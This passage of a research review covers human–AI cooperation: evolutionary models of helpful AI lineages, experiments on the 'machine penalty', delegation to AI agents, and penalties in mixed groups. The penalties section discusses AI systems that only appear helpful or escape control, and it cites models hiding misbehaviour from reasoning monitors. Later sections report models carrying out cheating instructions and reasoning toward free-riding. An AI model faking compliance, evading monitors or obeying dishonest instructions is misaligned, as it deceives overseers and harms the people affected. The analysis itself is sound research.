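| Highest h, if targeting is perfect | 0.56 | 0.20 |

Between the two thresholds, people would see AI systems still helping them while the human population headed for decline. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population declines to zero if the AI population can outgrow it without human support.

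The outcome is different if AI systems can't restore themselves at all. A smaller human population can repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AI population, which then does less harm. In one simulation with s = 0.8, where only 20% of instances helped, the human population fell, the AI population collapsed, and people recovered until AI systems became numerous again. Complete dependence prevents human extinction in the model, as Butler's argument suggests, but not repeated declines.

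If AI systems can partly restore themselves, the two populations enter a race. A larger human population has more capacity for repair, which makes helping more valuable and supports further human growth. A growing AI population makes any shortage of help more harmful. Lo and Zhao simulated this race 1,000 times from the same starting point, with targeting at 98%. In 52% of the runs, the favoured share of helping passed 32% within ten human generations, and the human population then kept growing. The runs differed only in when failures happened. In the successful run that Lo and Zhao show, five failures during the first human generation slowed the growth of the AI population, while the unsuccessful run had only one failure in that period.

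These results depend heavily on the equation for human growth, which Lo and Zhao assume rather than derive from production, wages or birth rates. Richer societies often have fewer children, so a service that makes people better off won't necessarily increase their number. It may be better to interpret the human population as people's total capacity to support AI systems, including their money and skills as well as their number. A fall to zero would then mean a loss of influence, but not necessarily extinction.

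Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values for failure rates, costs, accuracy and the required share, assuming that AI systems couldn't restore themselves. Helping exceeded the required share in 2.4% of the combinations, or in 36.4% when people also gave a 20% reward in normal times. Regular rewards therefore seem to be a more dependable incentive than rescue after rare failures. However, nobody has measured the sampled quantities, so the percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of survival.

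### A model in which behaviour doesn't evolve

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about mutual benefit. Its model tracks the physical, psychological and social condition of people and AI systems. In a simplified version with one quantity for each side, people and AI systems each receive constant support b, lose a fraction q of their current level per unit of time, and gain w times the other side's level. Both levels settle at b/(q − w) if q is greater than w. If w is greater, each side's growth feeds the other's and neither level settles.

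Chakraborty's general condition has the same form. Coexistence is stable if the forces that limit growth, including governance and losses from conflict, are stronger than the gains that humans and AI give each other. Stronger governance therefore makes the condition easier to meet.

Of the 1,225 starting combinations of AI development and governance simulated, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7.0% to a state with little benefit for either side. Domination was more likely when AI started at a high level of development. Removing governance lowered an index of coexistence from 0.991 to 0.320, and excessive governance lowered it to 0.352 by holding back useful AI development. The parameters are illustrative. Under the theorem's conditions, every starting point leads to the same equilibrium, so a system with three possible outcomes cannot meet those conditions.

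More fundamentally, Chakraborty's model, unlike Lo and Zhao's, assumes that society always moves in the direction that raises a combined score for safety, mutual benefit and similar goals. No one in Chakraborty's model can gain by contributing less, but the lineages and targeters in Lo and Zhao's model can, which is why mutual benefit there may undermine itself. A stable balance of the kind Chakraborty describes would also have to last when participants can gain by contributing less.

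### Penalties and apparent compliance

As long as people control where AI systems run, they can also restrict those they judge unhelpful. Lo and Zhao find that such penalties favour helpful systems only when they are moderately severe. A lineage loses less by accepting a weak penalty than by helping, so the penalty must be strong enough to make helping worthwhile. But evaluators sometimes penalise helpful systems by mistake, and these systems lose more as the penalty grows. A lineage that merely appears helpful, or operates where people can't restrict it, avoids these losses. Once the penalty is severe enough, such a lineage outgrows one that really helps.

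More accurate evaluation widens the range of useful penalties. If evaluators never made mistakes, no penalty would be too strong, provided that helping took less effort than pretending to help or escaping control. If pretending or escaping takes less effort than helping, no penalty can make genuinely helping the best strategy. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which penalising AI models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning led them, under strong pressure, to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop.

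To impose penalties, people also need skills that don't depend on AI. Lo and Zhao treat these skills as another kind of insurance. If keeping them reduces people's growth by 30%, and there are 50 AI generations in each human one, then selection favours keeping the skills in the whole human population when an AI failure strikes in one AI generation in 100. When failures strike in one in 500, selection favours keeping them in only about 32% of the population. Reliable AI could therefore weaken human control before anyone decided to give it up. These numbers assume that only people with independent skills have children in a generation when AI fails. That assumption is extreme, but a milder loss would further weaken the incentive to keep the skills.

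### What remains when restrictions end

Suppose penalties have worked and nearly all AI systems are helpful. If people then lift the restrictions and support systems regardless of behaviour, helping again lowers a system's payoff and brings no reward. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.2, a lineage that always helps typically shrinks by about 18% relative to an unhelpful one in each AI generation. Even if it starts with 99 times as many instances, it loses its majority after about 23 generations, or 6 to 23 years.

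Helping can erode much more slowly if people still target some of their support. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases, with 50 AI generations in each human one. Penalties and rewards first established a high level of helping and then ended. During the first human generation afterwards, an average of at least 87% of AI behaviour was still helpful in each case. Selection favoured only 48%, 20% and 38% in the long run, but AI behaviour typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to come close to those levels. In the second case, people could so have seen decades of good behaviour from an AI population that was moving towards too little help for them to survive.

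A process that takes centuries may never finish, because the technology, the costs and people's responses would all change first. Most of the model's long-run predictions have this problem, because they assume that the AI population has already reached the behaviour that selection favours. The predicted direction of change is therefore more informative than the predicted final level.

The outcome also depends on the starting mix, because selection can only spread behaviour that already exists. If restrictions eliminate every fully unhelpful lineage, the population moves towards the least helpful one that remains, although retraining creates new variants and one of them could be even less helpful. If people begin to reward helpful systems before the restrictions end, selection favours some helping from the start. If they begin later, helpful lineages have to recover from whatever share they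 have left, and in the example without targeting, a delay of 50 AI generations would typically reduce that share from 99% to less than 0.5%.

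## Experiments on how people treat machine partners and delegates

Most of the models so far assume that people respond only to what they earn, whoever or whatever they are dealing with. Experiments can test this by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing only what people know about their partner. People often cooperate less with a machine than with a person, even when the machine behaves the same way, and psychologists call this difference the *machine penalty*.

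### Signals, disclosure and exploitation

*Cooperating with machines* (Jacob Crandall and colleagues, 2018) paired people with a learning algorithm in repeated games. The algorithm could send ready-made messages, such as proposals and threats. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), these messages roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation and brought it close to the level that two people reach.

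Telling people that their partner is a machine can make them cooperate less. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which nearly 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot. The researchers misled some players about which it was. Bots presented as people got more cooperation than real people did, but lost this advantage when players knew they were bots. The researchers had hoped that players would get over their distrust once they saw how a known bot behaved, but Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had failed at this goal.

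Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because people also take advantage of machines that have already cooperated. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues showed this in 2021 with 604 people in the United States, each of whom played one game. In the trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 points while the first player gets nothing. By then, the second player knows that the first has cooperated and doesn't have to predict what they will do. Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when the first player was a person, but only 34% did when it was an AI agent.

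Players who moved first trusted AI agents about as often as they trusted people (78% and 74%, respectively). In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with people and 36% with AI agents. The American participants therefore expected machines to cooperate but were less willing to cooperate in return. Those who exploited an AI agent in either game rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6.

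This means that adding machines to a population changes how often people cooperate, even if the machines behave exactly as people do. If half of the first players in the trust game were AI agents, the share of second players who cooperate would fall from 75% to about 55%, without any change in payoffs or any imitation.

### Norms about helping machines

People also cooperate to show others that they are trustworthy, and helping a machine may show this less clearly. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) examined this in five studies with 7,917 people, reported in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*. In the main game, a helper could share money with a beneficiary who had none. A punisher could then give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of a selfish helper's money. Another player then saw what the helper or the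 punisher had done and decided how much money to entrust to that person.

| | Human beneficiary | Bot beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punished a refusal to share | 48% | 27% |
| Trust gained by sharing | 54 points | 36 points |
| Trust gained by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

The last two rows give the difference, in percentage points, between trust in those who shared or punished and trust in those who didn't. These results could reinforce each other. Helpers have less reason to share with a bot if they are unlikely to be punished for refusing, and punishers have less reason to punish if doing so earns them little trust. Reputation models that treat all refusals to help alike would not capture this effect.

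Bots did much better as punishers. They gained 19 points of trust by punishing selfish people, and human punishers gained 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even people who wouldn't mind cheating an agent may therefore accept one that refuses to help cheaters.

In the later studies, helpers and punishers gained more trust from people who believed that most others approved of helping or punishing. Telling people how many others thought helping was the right thing to do tended to narrow the gap between bots and humans, but only under certain conditions. Part of the penalty for bots may come from uncertainty about what other people approve of.

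How people treat a machine also depends on who receives its earnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed the instructions of earlier experiments and found that they differed widely on this point and often left it unclear. In the paper's own experiment with 1,198 people, participants were considerably more generous to a machine, and more willing to return its favours, if they knew a person would receive its earnings than if they knew nobody would. When the instructions didn't specify who would receive the earnings, participants showed little concern for the machine's payoff.

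People who exploit a machine in the laboratory may do so because they believe nobody loses by it. If so, they might exploit machines less in ordinary commerce, where most agents work for somebody, and more when dealing with the AI systems in Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which would keep their own earnings. Trade with those systems would then have to depend more on enforceable contracts, because people would feel less obliged to deal fairly.

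### Is the penalty the same everywhere?

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the American experiment with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments. The AI agents in both countries cooperated as often as people in the same role had.

| People who cooperated | With a person | With an AI agent |
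|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent also felt guiltier about it than Americans did, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7. The countries clearly differ in the trust game, but the data don't rule out a penalty in Japan. The drop there from 66% to 56% could be chance, but the results also fit a real drop of that size or larger. Karpus and colleagues mention Japan's animist traditions as a possible influence but didn't test this.

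A model calibrated on Americans could therefore be wrong about people in Japan, even if the machines and payoffs were identical. Han and colleagues say that current models of hybrid populations can't capture such differences between societies.

### Fair machines and generous ones

Language models can negotiate in ordinary language, which the earlier agents couldn't. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, each player could send two messages before every decision in a prisoner's dilemma. The participants, all students at Chinese universities, played ten rounds, each with a new partner. Some played with people and others with GPT-4 agents instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The fair agents were told to care about fairness but to give slightly more weight to their own interests.

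Students cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents than with people, and almost a full standard deviation less with the selfish agents. The difference for the fair agents was only 0.11 standard deviations and could easily have been chance. But each group had only 144 students, so a reduction of up to about a third of a standard deviation is still possible.

In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, a 2024 preprint by Wang, Song and colleagues, people cooperated more with fair agents, which sometimes defected, than with cooperative agents, which always cooperated. This result is hard to explain by payoffs. Players earned 70 each if both cooperated and 40 each if both defected, while a lone defector earned 80 and a lone cooperator 10. Cooperating instead of defecting therefore reduced a player's earnings by 10 if the partner cooperated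 and by 30 if the partner defected, so people gave up less by cooperating with the cooperative agents.

People cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises, as the fair agents did. The agents also differed in what they wrote and how they bargained, so the broken promises may not have caused the cooperation. People may have seen the cooperative agents as easy targets. When students guessed how many others had cooperated with these agents, their answers split between high and low figures, perhaps because some expected people to cooperate in return and others expected them to exploit the agents.

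The machine penalty persisted in one respect with the fair agents. Students agreed to cooperate with these agents more often than with people, but also broke those agreements more often. As a result, the overall rate of cooperation was roughly the same with agents as with people.

This suggests a further drawback of the Samaritan agents in the population models. Unconditional help leaves people's incentives unchanged, and in this experiment it also seems to have weakened whatever makes people cooperate against their own interest.

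### One conversation can be enough

People who expect to meet again have a selfish reason to cooperate. Anwar and Georgalos studied 234 people in Britain who each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, mostly against GPT-5.2. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted five rounds on average. Each player earned 30 per round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while a lone defector earned 37 and a lone cooperator nothing.

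The possibility of further rounds turns this prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Compare a player who always defects with one who starts by cooperating but defects once the partner has defected. These are their average earnings over a whole game:

| Own strategy | Partner reciprocates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocate | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

Compared with always defecting, reciprocating gains 45 points if the partner reciprocates and loses 17 if the partner always defects. It is therefore better if the chance of meeting a reciprocator is above 17/62, or about 27%. GPT-5.2 started by cooperating in at least 98% of the games without chat, and usually copied the other player's last move. Yet about 40% of people who couldn't chat with it behaved as if they had decided always to defect. At the experiment's exchange rate of £0.08 per point, this cost them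 an average of about £3.60 each, out of typical total earnings of about £15.

A single chat before each game raised people's cooperation from 49% to 84%, and the strategy of always defecting almost disappeared. Chatting before every round raised cooperation only slightly more, to 85%. This fits a stag hunt, in which people mainly need to know what their partner will do. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

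When people could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person. This advantage is uncertain, partly because the two groups played at different universities and one had 120 seconds to chat while the other had 40. The group without chat also played at a different university from the two groups that chatted with the AI, but location alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points. No pairs of people played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether there was a machine penalty for chat to remove.

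People can also treat machines and humans alike when they can't see what each player did. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, 236 participants played a public goods game for ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot. The researchers told some groups that the bot was a person and others that it was an AI. Any effect of the label on the average contribution was smaller than 5 tokens out of a possible 100. Players could hardly single out the bot for worse treatment, because their contributions went to everyone and they saw only the group's total.

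### When people can choose their partner

In most of these experiments, the researchers assign partners, but Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, let people choose their own. Across three studies with 975 participants, a selector received 10 points and could keep them or invest them in one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were GPT-4o bots.

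The bots were better partners. In the first study they returned 19.1 points on average, while human candidates in the same groups returned 11.4. Their messages were also more than twice as long, so a selector who always picked the longer answer would almost always have found a bot. But when the bots' identity was hidden, selectors chose bots and people about equally often. They attributed some of the bots' generosity to people and some of the people's selfishness to bots.

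In the second study, some groups could see which candidates were bots. Selectors in these groups at first chose people 53% of the time and bots 36%, and otherwise kept their points. In the second half of the ten rounds, they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%. Disclosure made selectors less likely to choose bots at first, but it let them learn how much better the bots were. The third study found the same pattern over 18 rounds.

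This differs from the lasting harm that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues let people compare bots with human alternatives and choose the better one. In a repeated game with one assigned bot, a player who starts by defecting may never see how the bot would treat a cooperator.

In the first two rounds, selectors preferred people even though they expected bots to return more (13.7 points, against 12.1 for people). As in the American trust game, the initial reluctance to choose bots apparently reflected something other than expectations of what the machine would do.

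The study also offers some evidence on whether people copy successful machines. Human candidates saw the bots' offers and could see that selectors increasingly chose the bots, but they didn't become more generous. We would expect this if people imitate strategies that earn more. At the returns in the first study, a chosen bot kept 10.9 points and a chosen person 18.6, so selectors would have had to choose bots 1.7 times as often as people for the bots to earn as much. In the second half of the second study, they chose bots only 1.4 times as often. Generous agents can therefore win most partnerships without giving people a reason to imitate them.

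People can also be too forgiving of AI partners. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, found that people in a repeated trust game initially trusted AI and human partners equally. As the game went on, they invested more in the AI and were more willing to invest again after it let them down. If people overlook failures by AI systems that they would hold against a person, they will target their support less accurately. In Lo and Zhao's model, this makes helping less worthwhile for AI systems.

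### How expectations change a stag hunt

The population models calculate whether cooperation pays from how often partners really cooperate. People have to act on what they expect. In the report's first stag hunt, where mutual cooperation pays 4, cooperating is the better choice if the partner will cooperate with a probability above two thirds. Suppose half of the population are machines that always cooperate, but people expect them to do so only with probability m. If a share y of people cooperate, and everyone knows this, joining in looks worthwhile when

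0.5y + 0.5m > 2/3.

| Expected cooperation by machines | Share of people who must already cooperate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 80% | 53% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 33% | 100% |

The machines behave the same way in every row. If people expect only 60% of them to cooperate, a population in which half of the people start out cooperating will end up defecting, even though everyone would have done better by cooperating. If people expect less than a third of the machines to cooperate, people will end up defecting even in a population where every person starts out cooperating.

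People can correct their low expectations of machines if they keep meeting them and can tell which partners are machines. But this has to happen before too many people have stopped cooperating. An operator could speed it up by letting people talk to the machines first, as the British experiment suggests, or by publishing records of how the machines behaved.

Better information would not remove a penalty against machines that comes from a lack of guilt. Suppose guilt lowers the payoff for defecting against a cooperating person from 3 to 2, while the payoff for doing the same to a machine stays at 3. Cooperating with people is then the better choice if they cooperate more than half of the time, but machines must cooperate more than two thirds of the time. People with accurate expectations can therefore still treat equally reliable humans and machines differently.

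Evidence about what people expect from machines is mixed. In the American prisoner's dilemma, 51% expected the AI to cooperate and 59% expected a person to, a difference that could be due to chance. *Human Trust of AI Agents* describes a guessing game won by whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average guess. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects others to do the same, everyone guesses zero. People guessed lower numbers against language models than against other people, and more of them chose zero, so they seem to have expected the models to reason well. Expectations may therefore differ between games, and a single value of m for all machines would be too simple.

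### Playing through a delegate

People will also send machines to act for them. Researchers have studied this with the *collective-risk dilemma*, in which a group loses its savings with some probability unless its members' contributions reach a target. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) used groups of six. Each player had 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of 120, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose whatever they had left.

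If every player contributes 20, the group reaches the target and each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 4 on average. When the other five have contributed a total of 100, the sixth does best to add the missing 20. When the others have contributed nothing, the sixth cannot reach the target alone, so contributing is pointless. In this way the game resembles a stag hunt. It also resembles a snowdrift game, because each player would prefer somebody else to make up a shortfall.

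Groups whose members all played through artificial agents contributed more and reached the target more often than groups of people who played for themselves. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because a person who chooses a strategy in advance can't give in to temptation later or stop contributing in anger when someone else gives too little. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with agents. Participants also wrongly believed that agents would contribute less than people, and this kind of mistake raises the threshold in the stag hunt.

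A commitment also prevents people from correcting errors. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Inês Terrucha and colleagues, 2025), groups played the game twice, and people could reprogram their agents in between. People who delegated contributed more when the choice of contributions was limited, but they didn't reach the target more often, because some groups narrowly missed it. Suppose five agents contribute 20 each and the sixth stops at 18. The total is 118, which is 2 units short of the target, so the group has a 90% chance of losing everything. A person who was still playing could have added the 2 units.

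In Terrucha and colleagues' earlier model, people contribute less when agents contribute more. The experiments show that people's contributions also depend on whether the agents are outsiders or act for the players. An agent that acts for a player spends that player's money, so the player still bears the cost.

In research described by Petrova (2026) in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that an AI was deciding for their partner. When they were unsure, they behaved normally, and many secretly used the AI themselves. A person who delegates therefore has a reason to hide it, although others may need to know about a delegate to learn how far they can rely on it.

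### Delegates that cheat

Delegation seems to do more harm when cheating is profitable and the victim is outside the group. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they made the report themselves. Fewer than one in five chose full honesty when they could instead set a machine a general goal between accuracy and profit. Cheating was less common when they had to give the machine an explicit rule for what to report.

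Setting a goal for the machine let people get a dishonest result without asking for a lie. Köbis and colleagues also tested written instructions to language models. People didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people, but the models were much more likely than people to carry out an instruction to cheat fully. Explicit prohibitions in the models' instructions reduced this obedience but usually didn't eliminate it.

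These results don't contradict those from the collective-risk dilemma, where people chose a definite strategy and could save their own money by contributing. In the die task, cheating cost only the experimenters money. Together, the experiments suggest that delegation makes people follow their plan more closely, and that vague instructions make a selfish plan easier to adopt.

This weakens the population models' assumption that a designer can decide how agents behave. Even if a developer builds an agent that can be honest, its user may choose a dishonest setting. A penalty on explicit instructions to cheat would also miss the users who only asked for more profit.

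### Who checks the delegate?

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* presents a theoretical model in which many people rely on AI and each must decide whether to check its work. They keep delegating as long as the results seem good enough and change their approach when they notice too many errors. The model treats this as a prisoner's dilemma among the users, because choices that suit each person can together lower the quality of shared knowledge.

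Suppose, for example, that a user loses 1 by checking an answer, and that checking catches any error. If an error goes unchecked, the user loses 20 and other people lose 80 in total. A user who considers only their own losses will check if more than 5% of answers are wrong. Counting everyone's losses, checking is worthwhile if more than 1% are wrong. When the error rate is between 1% and 5%, nobody checks, although everyone would be better off if all users did.

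More reliable AI can leave people worse off. At an error rate of 6%, everyone checks the AI's answers, and society's loss is 1 per answer. At 4%, people stop checking, and the average loss rises to 4. People are better off than they were at 6% only when the error rate falls below 1%.

The paper argues that communication and institutional norms can prevent such an outcome by making checking a social commitment. In the example, at an error rate of 4%, a penalty of more than 0.2 for each unchecked answer would be enough, because a user who checks would lose 1 and one who doesn't would lose more than 1 on average. But somebody would have to find out who had checked. The paper's strategies also haven't been tested in comparable experiments.

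### Small stakes, short games and changing habits

Almost all these experiments involve small sums, such as the bonus of up to $2 that American participants could win in the trust game and prisoner's dilemma. If guilt doesn't grow with the money at stake, larger sums would make people treat humans more like machines. In the stag hunt above, guilt worth 1 unit lowers the threshold for cooperating with people from 67% to 50%. If all the payoffs were ten times as large and guilt stayed the same, it would lower the threshold only to about 65%. But people might feel guiltier about taking larger sums, so experiments still need to test this prediction.

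The games are also short compared with the processes in the models. People who played GPT-5.2 without chat were still learning when the experiment ended. Mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three. The experiments do not measure the intensity of selection either, and many of the thresholds for fixed agents depend on it. To measure it, an experiment would have to show people what others, including machines, earn and record whom they copy.

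Growing familiarity with AI may also have changed the results. The American and Japanese data predate the release of ChatGPT, and most of the experiments in which people treated machines as well as they treated humans came later. But the later studies usually also allowed conversation or gave people repeated experience of their partners, so the comparison can't show that attitudes have changed. Repeating the original trust game in both countries with the same instructions would separate the effect of familiarity from that of conversation.

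Machines' behavior can also change with the underlying model. Jiang and colleagues found that five other language models behaved much like GPT-4o under the same instructions. But in simulations by Wang and colleagues, fair agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke their promises more often than those based on GPT-4. An update could therefore change how an agent behaves while people still rely on what they learned about the previous version.

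## Rules and penalties that keep mixed groups cooperating

Since an agent's behaviour can change, a group of people and agents may want rules that make cooperation the better choice whatever its members are like. The usual method is to monitor members and penalise those who defect.

### How large a penalty has to be

In a public goods game with seven players, each player receives 20 tokens and the common pot is multiplied by 1.6, so each token contributed returns about 0.23 tokens to every player. If all seven contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. A player who keeps all 20 while the other six contribute everything ends up with about 47.4, which is 15.4 more.

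A penalty removes this temptation if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from defecting.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) builds a system of rules for AI agents in which penalties must be larger when inspections are rarer. If an inspector checks half of the players in each round, the penalty must be at least 30.9 tokens. If the inspector checks one in ten, it must be at least 154.

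Mistakes raise the minimum penalty, because contributors can be penalised too. Deterrence depends on the difference between a free rider's chance of a penalty and a contributor's. If those chances are 50% and 10%, the penalty must be at least 38.6 tokens. If they are equal, no penalty works, and if contributors face the higher chance, penalties discourage contributing. In Lo and Zhao's model, very severe penalties also favour systems that only appear to help.

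### Agents that a fine doesn't reach

A fine can't take more than an agent has. If an agent holds 20 tokens and the inspector checks half of the players, free-riding gains it 15.4 tokens and loses it at most 10 on average, however large the official fine. The inspector would have to catch at least 77% of free riders to deter it. An agent with fewer than 15.4 tokens would free-ride even if certain to be caught. Salib and Goldstein want to solve this problem by letting AI systems own property. An agent's owner could also deliberately create the problem by withdrawing the agent's earnings after every round.

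Another agent may have plenty of tokens and care little about losing them. Suppose its developer trained it to finish a job quickly, and it values the time saved by defecting at 15.4 but each token at only 0.1. If half of the offences are detected, the fine would have to be at least 309 tokens to deter it. If it placed no value on tokens, no fine would deter it, but suspension still might, because that would delay the job.

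The owner would often pay the fine, so the agent's behaviour changes only if the owner finds it worthwhile to change the agent. With a fine of 40 tokens and a 50% chance of detection, an agent that free-rides for 100 rounds earns its owner an extra 1,543 tokens and costs 2,000 in fines on average, a net loss of 457. If retraining the agent costs 1,000, the owner does better to keep paying the fines. A fine of 60 raises the net loss to 1,457, which makes retraining cheaper. The total fines must therefore exceed the gain from free-riding plus the cost of correcting the agent, and whoever imposes them must know who the owner is.

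### Who pays for enforcement

Under *peer punishment*, the players themselves penalise free riders. In many experiments, a player can pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. At that rate, deterring a free rider in the game above takes 6 tokens, which remove 18. If one player pays all 6 and the free rider contributes 20 in the next round, the punisher gets back only 4.6 tokens in that round, while the five other contributors gain 4.6 each and pay nothing.

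The players could share the cost of punishment. If each of the other six is ready to spend 1 token to punish a free-rider, free-riding doesn't pay. As long as everyone contributes, nobody has to spend anything, so a player who is no longer willing to punish loses nothing, and nobody else can tell. But the remaining five can then remove only 15 tokens, and free-riding pays again. When somebody free-rides, the players who punish earn less than those who don't. If players copy those who are more successful, punishment becomes rarer still.

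*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *second-order free riders* for players who leave punishment to others, such as players who always cooperate. A Samaritan agent is one. If it replaced a punisher in the group of seven, free-riding would become profitable, even though the agent itself always contributed. An agent programmed to punish would have the opposite effect, because it wouldn't become lenient over time. People might accept it, since in Makovi and colleagues' experiments, bots that punished selfish players gained nearly as much trust as humans who did the same. But the agent's owner would have to pay for the punishment.

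The alternative is a prepaid common fund. Each player pays a fee, say 3 tokens, before anyone contributes, and the fund pays an inspector. Because the fee payments show who supports enforcement even when everyone contributes, the fund can also fine those who refuse to pay. Any fine above 3 tokens is enough to deter refusal. Players pay the fee even when nobody breaks the rules, so each ends up with 29 tokens instead of 32. Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared the two systems in a 2010 model in which people copy successful players. Peer punishers did better unless the fund penalised people who refused to pay, in which case the fund did better.

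### Choosing a group with penalties

If people prefer to live under penalties, a government may not need to impose them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people have this preference in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*. In every round, participants chose between a group without sanctions and one where members could punish or reward each other. Players who care only about money would never pay to punish, so the choice of group shouldn't matter to them. Participants initially preferred the group without sanctions, but nearly all eventually moved to the group with them, where free-riding almost disappeared.

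Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave the same choice to groups of seven language-model agents for 15 rounds, using the payoffs above. A token of punishment removed 3 tokens and a token of reward added 1. These are some of the results, with the human figures for comparison:

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
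|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last two models were trained to reason at length before answering. o1-mini's written reasoning included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Each figure for a model comes from only five runs.

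Llama matched the human outcome with rewards instead of punishment, but rewards are a less reliable way to sustain cooperation. To make contributing worthwhile, the other six members would have to give each contributor about 2.6 tokens more than they gave a free rider in every round, whereas a threat of punishment uses no tokens while everyone obeys. A member who accepted these rewards but gave none would save 15.4 tokens a round, exactly what a free rider gains in the original game. The groups of GPT-4o agents almost never punished anyone, so deterrence probably does not explain their contributions. The models may have tended to contribute anyway.

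That tendency doesn't seem to have lasted. Tewolde and colleagues tested six newer models in four one-shot dilemmas, and all of them defected throughout, whether or not they reasoned first. One-shot games give less reason to cooperate than 15-round games do, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

### Agents that punish the wrong players

Experiments with people usually find that the option to punish raises contributions. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found the reverse in some language models. Groups of four agents played for ten rounds. Each agent received 20 points per round, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each member. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one model by about half of the endowment.

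Reluctance to pay for punishment can't explain this, because most models bought it in nearly every run. Keeping all 20 points gained a player 12, so 4 points of punishment were enough to deter it. The models that spent most on punishment also tended to have the largest falls in contributions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also finds slightly lower contributions with punishment, at every model size tested. It reports that agents who contributed more could attract more punishment, which may be the reason, since the deterrence condition implies that punishing high contributors makes contributing less attractive. Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger ones might be better at directing punishment at low contributors.

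A market experiment also gave poor results for peer punishment. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 agents based on DeepSeek-V3 trade three goods for 200 rounds, while the researchers added more and more programmed cheats. These are the total gains of an average honest agent under five of the eight sets of rules:

| Rules | Total gain |
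|---|---|
| A mediator carries out trades | 1,556 |
| A central regulator fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Conversation only | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Agents pay to punish each other | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the last result to second-order free-riding. That can't be the whole explanation, because if nobody had punished, the agents should have done about as well as with conversation only. The punishment itself may have done the damage, since each unit spent on punishing destroyed another 3 units. Each set of rules was run only once, so the small differences in the middle of the table may be due to chance.

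The regulator acted when an agent cheated in more than 40% of its recent trades or cheated the same partner at least three times in five rounds. An agent that cheated in a third of its trades and spread the cheating among its partners would trigger neither rule, so a larger fine would not affect it.

The mediator did best because it made cheating impossible instead of penalising it. If both agents handed over their goods, the mediator delivered both sets. Tewolde and colleagues also found mediation and contracts the most effective of the arrangements they tested. Contracts failed in Ng and Shen's market mainly because agents made only 2,717 trades under them, compared with 12,563 with conversation only. Mediation protects only exchanges that a third party can carry out.

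### Enforcers with interests of their own

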